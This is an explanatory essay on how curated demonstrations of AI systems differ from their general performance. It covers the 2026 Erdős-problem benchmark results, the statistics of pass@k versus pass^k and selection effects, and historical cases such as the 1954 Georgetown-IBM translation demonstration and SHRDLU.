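# Curated demonstrations and general performance in claims about AI capability

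## What a demonstration claims and what it leaves out

A curated demonstration is a display of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in which someone who knew or could influence the result chose the task, the output shown, the conditions or the presentation. Launch videos are curated demonstrations, as are many landmark engineering projects and headline test scores. Most people who ask what a system can do want to know its general performance, which is how often it succeeds under ordinary conditions on the range of tasks users bring to it. Much of this use is open-ended, which means the user sets the task, the goal may be vague and nothing automatically checks whether the result is correct.

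Mathematics provided an unusually clear case in 2026, because software can check proofs. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. AI companies announced solutions to several during the year. In September the research organisation Epoch AI turned some of the unsolved ones into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. Bloom picked 68 conjectures, all open as of August, that he thought both difficult and important. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each AI model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

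In the official run, Epoch AI tested five models, and four of them solved nothing. With one try at each problem at a fixed price, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247, a score of 3%. Epoch AI also let Astra try again outside the official run, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the problems at least once. All this took over $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

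Even the figure of two depends on an accounting rule, which Adamczewski and Bloom explain in a footnote to *FrontierMath Erdős*. During the official run, Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two form such a set, and Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any other such set of the same size could be smaller by at most some constant factor. Astra showed that no such constant exists. This was probably the longest-standing open Erdős problem, but the disproof counts among the five and not the two because it went over the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software metered the run at an older model's rates, and at the actual prices the disproof cost $405.

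Adamczewski and Bloom built the benchmark because earlier announcements had offered outsiders no such choice of figures. They call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". In their own records, the cheapest successful attempts, one for each of the five problems, cost about $1,600 in total. A press release could truthfully have reported that Astra had settled five significant open problems with about $1,600 of computing, and left out more than $218,000 of other attempts.

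### The system under test

"Astra solved five problems" is shorthand for a result that a model produced with the help of other software. A model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Epoch AI placed the model inside a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software through which a model attempts a task. The harness gave it a command line, a text editor, a gauge of remaining time and money, a memory, a way to delegate parts of the job to subagents, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. An agent is a model in a harness that works through many steps towards a goal on its own. These distinctions are harder to draw in commercial products. Scientific American explained that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is several models combined in one opaque framework.

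Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget or human help. Its effect varies. On an earlier set of open conjectures, neither the elaborate agent nor the library of papers improved on a basic agent with few tools, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, whereas larger budgets and repeated tries took Astra from two problems to five. A claim about what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it describes the harness and effort behind the result.

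### Four kinds of selection

Selection can start with the choice of which tasks to report. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. It put the total computing cost of the ten at roughly $2,000 but did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve, an omission Willison (2026) noticed the same day. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company "did try other major problems without success", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

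For a much larger release in October, OpenAI did report how many problems it had posed. Its agents had solved at least 372 out of about 4,000, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), though the company did not say which ones they had failed to solve. The true success rate could be higher or lower than the 9% these figures imply. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the agents may have solved more. But only 127 of the 372 came with Lean code, so some of the rest may be wrong.

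A developer can also attempt every task and then choose among the outputs. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that its authors had solved but not published. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, so it did not select among the tasks. However, *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) states that for some problems the company submitted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, and they used successive versions of the model as its training continued. OpenAI thought at least five of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, and it no longer had confidence in another that it had initially thought was correct. It disclosed all of this, called the exercise "a fast sprint" and conceded that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner.

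A demonstration can also leave out the conditions behind a result, including the budget, the harness, the prompts and the human help. Chan examines an example from 2024 in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* OpenAI had announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic subjects. That score came from a prompt that made GPT-4o reason step by step, while the models it was compared with had answered without such a prompt. Under the same conditions as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The 1.5-point difference is larger than some of the gaps developers were advertising, such as the 0.4-point lead of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 on the same test.

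The presentation of a demonstration can mislead even when nothing is wrong with the task, the output or the conditions. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, whose website lists the problems, objected that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had located existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. The searches were useful, but readers could take "found" to mean that GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself.

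### Four kinds of claim

People draw very different conclusions from the same success. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) helps distinguish them by writing the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some tasks in some fields with some success rate. Each "some" is a blank, which a demonstration fills in once, often without disclosing the expense or the supervision. Public argument then tends to be about a version of the claim with much more ambitious entries.

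The most modest claim is an existence claim, that a system can do something at least once under some conditions. One success is enough, provided that it is correct and that the system produced it. In the Erdős case, Lean establishes correctness, and the absence of human guidance during the runs largely establishes that the system produced the result. Choosing open problems guards against contamination, the presence of test tasks or close copies of them in a model's training data, since nobody had a complete solution for the model to copy. Existence claims can be important. An OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known question in geometry, in May 2026, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats results of this sort as "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

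A reliability claim holds that the system succeeds on most or all attempts. Supporting it requires repeated attempts with the failures counted. Astra solved one of the Erdős problems in six attempts out of six and another in four out of four, but two others in only one attempt out of three. Epoch AI also gave it 172 attempts across 56 further conjectures, and every attempt failed. Someone shown only one success from this record could not tell whether Astra solves that problem every time or only occasionally. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agent projects in general: when the chance of success is low, one success may show that a task is feasible but provide little information about a typical attempt.

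A generality claim holds that the system will also do other things, so more attempts at the same problem do not support it. Testing it requires a sample of other tasks, ideally drawn in proportion to what users ask for. The 68 conjectures are not such a sample, because Bloom chose them for difficulty and interest, with an admitted bias towards his own favourite topics. The 3% is therefore not a success rate for mathematics in general, let alone for office work. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the benchmark tests solving problems but not finding them, and that finding the right question is the harder part of much research.

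Developers are often less careful. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites scores of 98% on a mathematics benchmark and 99.9% on a reasoning benchmark to support calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Whether such scores measure intelligence is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after. Much more impressive results leave the same question open. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used the company's model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers and confirmed that every step was valid. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* still raised the possibility that models of this kind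 would "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast".

The most demanding claim is a forecast that wider capability is near. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) objects that correct results "do not by themselves justify" this, because mathematics aims at significant truths and an understanding of how they connect, and proof is only a way to validate them. The objection is logically right, but forecasters have more evidence than the latest results. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that about five years earlier an OpenAI model scored 55% on a school arithmetic test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Measurements at several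 dates are the right sort of evidence for a forecast, but they do not show how far the trend will extend to work whose answers, unlike those in mathematics, are hard to check.

Each step therefore requires more evidence, from one genuine success, to a record of repeated attempts, to such a record over a fair sample of tasks, to several such records over time and a reason to expect the trend to continue. A later claim does not always depend on the earlier ones. Someone can accept that a system is unreliable today and still forecast that it will soon be dependable, since rare successes sometimes become routine, and this is a good part of the case for testing systems at their best. But the forecast depends on how quickly earlier rare successes became routine, which no single demonstration can show.

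### Who selects, and why

Developers have the clearest motive to publicize successes. Tao observes that the industry's financial incentives reward "demonstrable, quotable, benchmarkable achievement", and Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic turned hard mathematics into a form of marketing. Their investors gain from the same good news, so they have a reason to repeat it. Researchers outside the companies face milder pressure, because they usually need to solve a problem to get a paper out of it. Tao described the outcome as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

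All of this can happen without bad faith. Chan points out that it is hard to know how well a model performs. When Anthropic launched Claude 3, it compared the model with year-old GPT-4 scores because those were the ones in OpenAI's release announcement, and GPT-4 had improved since then.

Critics also select their examples, but they choose failures. For a time, many asked chatbots how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" and shared the wrong answers. A wrong answer proves that the system is not perfectly reliable, but it does not show how often the system fails or how it would handle a different question. Such examples also go out of date quickly. Tao warns that people confuse whether a capability claim is true with whether it is desirable. People who fear the technology can make this mistake as easily as people who sell it.

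Tests can also understate ability without anyone picking out failures. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent capable of a task may fail a benchmark because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) or a limit on how often it can use a service. They also note that when a benchmark has hundreds of tasks, it is too expensive to give each one the budget that would bring out a system's best work. In the Erdős benchmark, the obstacle is writing proofs in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the argument relied on. A model with the right idea could easily spend its $300 before it finished writing the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may "substantially underestimate mathematical ability" for this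 reason.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, many of them in proofs that OpenAI released that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 3% was therefore not a ceiling on AI in general, but the later count does not correct Astra's official score. The 17 include solutions by anyone, with or without AI, on any budget, and the October proofs came from a model that OpenAI had not released to the public.

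## What one chosen success says about ordinary performance

Epoch AI counted all of Astra's attempts on the Erdős problems, so readers could see how rare the successes were. Most demonstrations don't include that count. Elementary probability shows how much evidence is lost without it and which conclusions still hold.

### At least one success, or all of them

Suppose that a system completes a task with probability p each time it tries, and that no attempt influences another. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is whatever remains:

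pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that every attempt succeeds is:

pass^k = p^k

The chance of at least one success in n attempts and the chance that all n succeed both equal p when n is 1, but they diverge quickly as n grows. A system that fails 19 times out of 20 (p = 0.05) has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, since 0.95^50 is about 0.08. Its chance of succeeding twice in a row is 1 in 400. Its developer can therefore expect to get a success to demonstrate, even though a customer who tries it once should expect it to fail.

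An early code-writing experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) asked OpenAI's model Codex to write 164 short Python functions and tested them automatically. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to work.

Extra attempts help only if somebody can recognise the good one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance and picks the best of k outputs. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems at the first attempt and 77.5% when the experimenters used the tests to pick the best of 100 outputs. When they instead picked the output to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. A company choosing a clip for a launch video can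 pick the best output, as the oracle does, if its staff can tell good output from bad. Many users cannot, especially if they turned to the system because they could not do the task themselves.

The best settings also depend on the number of attempts. A language model's "temperature" setting controls how random its word choices are. For one small model in the same experiments, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because more varied outputs are more likely to include a correct one. Someone looking for one success among many attempts may therefore reasonably choose settings that make the typical attempt worse.

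Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents in jobs like customer service, where they should handle the same request correctly every time. Pass@k is more useful when failures are easy to detect and attempts are cheap to repeat. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a user needs 1/p attempts on average, or 20 when p = 0.05, and pays for all of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore counts failed attempts, recovery and human review in the cost of each success. By that measure, Astra's five Erdős solutions cost about $44,000 each in computing alone.

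### Long tasks

The formula for pass^k also applies to a single task with many steps. If an agent gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, even though a demonstration of any one step would look excellent.

This calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that errors are independent and that the agent can never correct one. The last assumption matters most. If the agent notices half of its errors and gets one more try at the step, again with a 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 97.4% and its chance of finishing the task rises to 59%. If it notices every error, it finishes 95% of the time. Two agents with the same skill at individual steps can therefore differ greatly on long tasks, and the same agent may do much better where it can find its mistakes with a compiler or a test than in open-ended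 use, where it has no such feedback.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined about 7,000 runs in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks with software tools, three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in most of the successful runs. An agent's next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list after an unlisted tool than after a listed one. Lee estimates that restarting runs three-quarters of the way through, if they were in the third that had followed the list least closely, would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. Lee interprets the drift from the list as a cause of failure, but it could partly be a symptom, because an agent already in trouble might also turn to unusual tools.

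### Estimating the rate from a record

Nobody observes p directly. A tester makes n attempts, counts c successes and has to estimate from those. The obvious method is to put c/n into the formulas in place of p, but Chen and colleagues show that this gives a biased estimate of pass@k. They instead ask how often a random choice of k attempts from the n on record would include at least one success. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the unbiased estimate is:

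pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With one success in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, since half of all possible choices of five attempts include the successful one. The obvious method, which treats the observed success rate as the true rate, gives 41%. The corresponding estimate of pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n attempts. The obvious method overestimates pass^k. For a system with eight successes in ten attempts, it gives a 33% chance of five successes in a row, while the unbiased estimate is 22%.

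For both estimates, *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the attempts must be independent and that n should be reasonably large compared with k. It warns against using the number of tests as the number of attempts, because a program that passes nine of ten tests has not succeeded in nine of ten attempts. For agents, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that earlier attempts must leave the environment unchanged. For example, an agent that booked a hotel room on its first attempt faces a different task on its second.

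A single attempt per task cannot provide this information. In 22.5% of Lee's model-task pairs, the model both succeeded and failed within three attempts, so the result of a one-run test would have depended on chance.

### The missing number of attempts

A reader of an announcement usually has to work backwards from a success to the system's success rate. Suppose the reader thinks the system succeeds either half the time (p = 0.5) or one time in fifty (p = 0.02), and considers the two equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the observation favours the rate under which it is more probable, by the ratio of its probabilities under the two rates.

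If the developer made one attempt and would have shown the result either way, a success is 25 times as probable for the better system. A reader who was 50% confident that the system was the better one should now be 96% confident. If the developer was instead prepared to make up to 200 attempts and show a success, the better system is almost certain to produce one, and the worse system has a 98.2% chance of doing so. The odds in favour of the better system are then only about 1.02 to 1, and the reader's confidence should rise from 50% to 50.4%.

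| Attempts the developer was prepared to make | Chance of a success to show if p = 0.5 | Chance of a success to show if p = 0.02 | Odds favouring p = 0.5 | Reader's confidence in p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% | 5.5 to 1 | 85% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 98% | 1.02 to 1 | 50.4% |

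The success looks the same in every row, so the reader needs to know how many attempts it was chosen from. Modest selection weakens the evidence only a little. If "the best of a few attempts", OpenAI's phrase about its First Proof submissions, meant the best of five, a verified success would still favour the better system by 10 to 1. A complete record can also reverse the conclusion, because one success in exactly 200 attempts would all but rule out a system that succeeds half the time.

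Readers who do not know the number of attempts have to allow for the possibility that the success was selected, and even a small chance of selection greatly lowers the odds. If there is a 10% chance that the developer picked the success from up to 200 attempts, and a 90% chance that it was an unselected first attempt, the odds fall from 25 to 1 to less than 5 to 1. With a 50% chance of selection, they fall to 1.5 to 1. A developer with a reliable system therefore benefits from publishing the number of attempts, since readers otherwise discount even honest first-try successes.

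Choosing among tasks has a similar effect. A system that solves only 2% of the problems it is given would solve about 80 out of 4,000, which is roughly how many OpenAI posed for its October mathematics release. Those 80 solutions would fill an impressive publication, even though the system would have a 98% chance of failing on the next problem.

### What an average hides

Publishing a success rate solves much of this problem, but an average over tasks doesn't show how reliably a model solves each one, which users care about. One model might always solve half the tasks in a benchmark and never solve the others, while a second solves every task half the time. Both would average 50%. Given five attempts at each task, the first still solves 50% of the tasks at least once, and the second solves 97%. If all five attempts must succeed, the first scores 50% and the second 3%.

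A test with one attempt per task cannot tell these models apart, and the margin of error gives no hint either. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty in an average score into two parts. For M tasks with N attempts each:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

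With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, both imaginary models have a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one due to chance. With ten attempts per task, the standard error falls to 1.6 points for the second model but stays at 5 for the first, because the first model's results depend only on which tasks the tester drew. The calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of the work in question. If somebody chose them deliberately, "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix", as Milletarì and Kundu put it.

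Real models fall between the two extremes. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them rather than 70.2%. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, report that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts at simulated business tasks and in all 20 attempts at 47.5% of the tasks. The second figure would be close to zero if every task had the same chance of success. Putting an average success rate into the formulas therefore exaggerates both what retries can achieve and how erratic the system is.

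Results also vary with the wording of a request, which the demonstrator usually chooses. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured this effect in more than twenty models on six benchmarks covering facts, mathematics, general knowledge and software tool use. They had a model rewrite each question in several ways and kept the versions that passed automatic checks for equivalence. Human annotators agreed with those checks in 97–98% of cases. For each question, the researchers recorded the share of wordings that a model answered correctly, which they call the question's accessibility.

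From these shares they calculate two scores. Access@k is the probability that a model answers at least one of k random wordings correctly, and Reliable@k is the probability that it answers all k. They correspond to pass@k and pass^k with the wording varied. For k = 2 there is an exact relation between them. If a model answers a random wording of some question correctly with probability a, it answers at least one of two correctly with probability 2a − a², and both with probability a². These add up to 2a. Averaged over all questions, with μ as the mean accessibility:

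Access@2 + Reliable@2 = 2μ

At a fixed average, each point of breadth a model gains lowers its reliability by a point. The model that always solves half the tasks scores 50% on both measures, while the one that solves every task half the time scores 75% on breadth and 25% on reliability. For larger k the changes are no longer equal, but Faghih and colleagues prove that greater breadth often still comes with lower reliability. Their result uses a curve for each model showing the share of questions whose accessibility reaches a given level. If two models have the same average and their curves cross once, the one with more questions at the high levels does at least as well on every Reliable@k and no better on any Access@k.

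The trade-off was common. Among 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most 2 points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of cases. Most of these reversals were small, but in 11 pairs both differences exceeded 2 points. On a test of tool use, for example, GPT-5.4-Mini led the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B by 9.6 points when all five wordings had to succeed but trailed it by 6.8 when one was enough. Average accessibility still ranked the full set of models much as ordinary accuracy did, so these findings matter more for comparing closely matched models and predicting what a user will experience than for telling strong models from weak ones.

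In a smaller experiment with four models on three benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues compared five attempts with one wording to one attempt with each of five wordings. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five attempts would succeed by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Testing a model by repeating a single prompt therefore tends to understate what it can do and overstate how reliable it will be for people who phrase requests their own way.

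Most of the models in this study are small or no longer current, and machine-generated paraphrases only approximate how real users write. Guessing also inflates some of the breadth. On MMLU, which has four options per question, making a new random guess on each of five tries gives a 76% chance of at least one correct answer.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve at all. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, gave two small models further training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose, but the number of problems solved at least once in many attempts did not. The models improved on problems they already solved fairly often, and stopped solving some that they had solved only occasionally. Suppose a model's chances on two problems change from 40% and 2%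 to 80% and zero. Its average accuracy rises from 21% to 40%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) falls from 93% to 50%. A developer looking for a rare success to publicise might prefer the older model, even though almost every user would prefer the newer one.

### The best of ten scores

Headline scores involve selection even when each one is a fair average. Suppose ten equally good models take a test with a standard error of 2 points, which is about what 400 tasks give at a score of 80%. The top score will go to the luckiest model. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the ten will be 1.54 standard errors above zero on average, so the winner will look about 3 points better than it is. It will also beat the runner-up by about 1 point on average, which is enough to announce a new record.

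On a fresh test, the winner should lose those 3 points, although nothing about it has changed. The same happens when one developer tries ten prompts or ten training snapshots of a single model and reports the best result. With a hundred, the expected exaggeration grows to 5 points. It shrinks when all the candidates answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set then helps all of them. The exaggeration matters little when the models really differ by 10 or 20 points, but it can make small leads misleading. Milletarì and Kundu complain that reports often present a single leading score with no measure of its uncertainty.

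### What a single success can prove

Defenders of demonstrations have a good argument. The writer Gwern Branwen gave a well-known version of it in 2020, during disputes over OpenAI's text generator GPT-3, when he wrote that sampling a model's outputs can prove that it has some piece of knowledge but not that it lacks it. GPT-3's outputs were partly random and depended heavily on how prompts were phrased. A wrong answer could therefore come from bad luck, an unsuitable setting or a confusing prompt, whereas a correct answer to a difficult question is rarely an accident. On this view, the question is whether any reasonable prompt works, and critics who publish a failure from a single prompt have learned very little.

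Critics sometimes tested GPT-3 badly. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* described how a tester could set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, and use a prompt for which the model's first choice happened to be wrong. GPT-3 would then give the wrong answer every time, even if generating several answers and ranking them would almost always have produced the right one. Results from Faghih and colleagues also suggest that a single failure can understate a model's ability. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the typical model failed some questions in their original wording but answered 64% of those correctly in at least one other wording.

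A selected success can be excellent evidence that a system can do a task at all, even when it is nearly worthless as evidence of reliability. By Bayes' rule, a success chosen from up to 200 attempts hardly helps to distinguish a success rate of 2% from one of 50%, because at least one success is very likely at either rate. But it favours a rate of 2% over a rate of one in a million by about 4,900 to 1.

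A single chosen success is good evidence of an ability only if accident is an implausible explanation. If a system without the ability would produce an acceptable output with probability q on each attempt, then the probability of getting at least one in k attempts is at most k × q. For a long proof in Lean, q is so small that even thousands of attempts would be very unlikely to produce one by accident, whereas ten random guesses at a four-option question include a correct one 94% of the time. Copying must also be implausible, whether from the training data or from hints in the prompt, since a long search for a working prompt can end with one that gives the answer away. The output also has to be checkable. When success is a matter of taste, as with a poem, the person who picks the best of 200 contributes part of the skill on display.

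Even when these conditions hold, the success rate and the range of tasks remain unknown. Different successes may also need different prompts, whereas a user usually has one set-up for everything. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested a prompt meant to make GPT-3 reject nonsensical questions by replying "Yo be real", and he reported every example he ran with it. GPT-3 sometimes gave that reply to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. These examples show that a prompt can bring out one ability and suppress another, but they do not give a failure rate for ordinary questions, because Davis chose the questions himself.

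The claim about absence is strictly right, because no number of failures proves that the success rate is zero. But failures can limit how high the rate plausibly is. If all n attempts fail, a success rate above roughly 3/n is implausible, because it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Kim and colleagues use this reasoning to conclude that a model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem has a success rate below about 1.2%. A short run of failures gives a much weaker limit. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the Erdős conjectures and all of them failed, which limits its average success rate on them to about 1.7%. But that is only about three attempts per conjecture, and three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% on any particular one.

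Such a ceiling applies to the prompt, settings and budget under which the failures occurred. A person who works under the same conditions may not need to know whether another prompt would have succeeded, but someone assessing whether a model could help an attacker does, because an attacker can search for that prompt and needs only one success.

A ceiling also applies only to the present version of a system. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%, and will usually fail all of 128 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five. The product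 of the success rates on the separate steps correlated strongly with success on the whole chain (coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96). A model can thus go from apparently being unable to do a task to succeeding fairly often without learning any new skill, because it has become more dependable at steps it could already perform.

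## Historical demonstrations and the first-step fallacy

People who call a demonstration a first step are predicting that a system that handles a small version of a task today will lead to one that handles the whole task later. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check. Demonstrations of translation in 1954, conversation about toy blocks around 1970 and quiz-show answers in 2011 all led people to expect much wider abilities, which arrived decades late or by other methods, or did not arrive at all.

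### Russian into English, 1954

The first public demonstration of machine translation took place on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English within seconds. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported on the front page of the New York Times that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store or the languages it could translate.

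The Georgetown-IBM system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructs how the rules worked. Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents, plus codes specifying which neighbouring entries the program should check. For the stem "ugl-", for example, the program printed "angle" if the next entry was the ending "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". Other rules reversed two adjacent items or left one untranslated.

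Leon Dostert, who directed Georgetown University's language institute, and the linguist Paul Garvin designed the sentences, dictionary and rules to fit one another. They left out negatives, questions and compound sentences. They stored whole verbs in the forms the sentences needed, so the program never had to work out a verb ending. Most of the more than 60 sentences were variations on a few patterns from chemistry, such as "They obtain iron out of ore" and "Copper is obtained out of ore". About 20 dealt with other subjects, and their dictionary entries were made specifically for the demonstration.

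Journalists preferred the sentences on other subjects. According to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, IBM's press release highlighted three of them, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", and nearly all the newspapers quoted these. He could find only 12 of the sentences in the reports of the time.

The demonstration was genuine in that the program ran, and it could have translated more chemistry sentences if someone had added the words and kept to the same patterns. Garvin later defended it as realistic because its rules covered word choice and word order, which every translator has to decide. But Hutchins concludes that nobody could have extended the treatment of the non-chemistry sentences to Russian in general. The people who wrote the dictionary entries for those sentences already knew the test, which made the entries a manual equivalent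 of contamination.

Dostert said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he called the experiment "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. But he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That would be an 80-fold increase in vocabulary with only a 17-fold increase in rules, which is plausible only if the rules describe Russian in general rather than just 60 sentences.

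The Georgetown group received its first large grant in 1956, after the Soviet Union had begun its own translation research. More than twenty researchers examined the coding of the 1954 system for a few months and then abandoned it. In 1962, they tried to produce useful translations with newer methods, but people still had to correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

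By then the American agencies that paid for such work were losing patience, and they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) describes a test in which people who read uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics papers worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also printed recent output from four systems, all translating the same article on space biology, followed by eleven of the sentences from 1954. The older sentences were easier to read. The committee wrote that early results on simple or selected text had been "deceptively encouraging".

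Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw. The four newer systems, two of them still prototypes, were translating text that nobody had prepared for them, whereas the 1954 system could handle only the sentences its makers had built it for. This is a fair defence of the newer systems. It also explains why the 1954 demonstration misled people. Its output read well because its makers had chosen the input, and when researchers stopped choosing the input, the quality fell even though their methods had improved.

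### Toy blocks and the combinatorial explosion

John Pierce, the committee's chairman, warned in 1966 that work with "miniature models of language" had proved seriously deceptive. A few years later, one such model, SHRDLU, was one of the most admired programs in AI. Terry Winograd wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970. It controlled a simulated robot arm above a simulated table holding coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could ask it in typed English to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put that block in the box. SHRDLU worked out what the pronouns referred to, moved obstacles aside, and could later answer questions about why it had made a move.

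Most people knew SHRDLU through a long dialogue that Winograd published. In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, he said that he had worked through the dialogue carefully, line by line. A question that resembled one in the dialogue would probably have worked too, but he had not tried to make SHRDLU usable by other people. The setting also helped, because the table held few objects with few properties, and the program's record of them was complete and always correct.

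Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, hoped that researchers could build many such "micro-worlds" and gradually extend them towards the real world. The mathematician James Lighthill gave the best-known argument against this hope in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), which he wrote for Britain's main funder of university science. The funder wanted an outsider's view of AI, and Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers, including Winograd. He found "rather respectable" progress in practical automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He was much more critical of work between these two areas, on machines that mimic human abilities without doing any useful job. SHRDLU fits this description.

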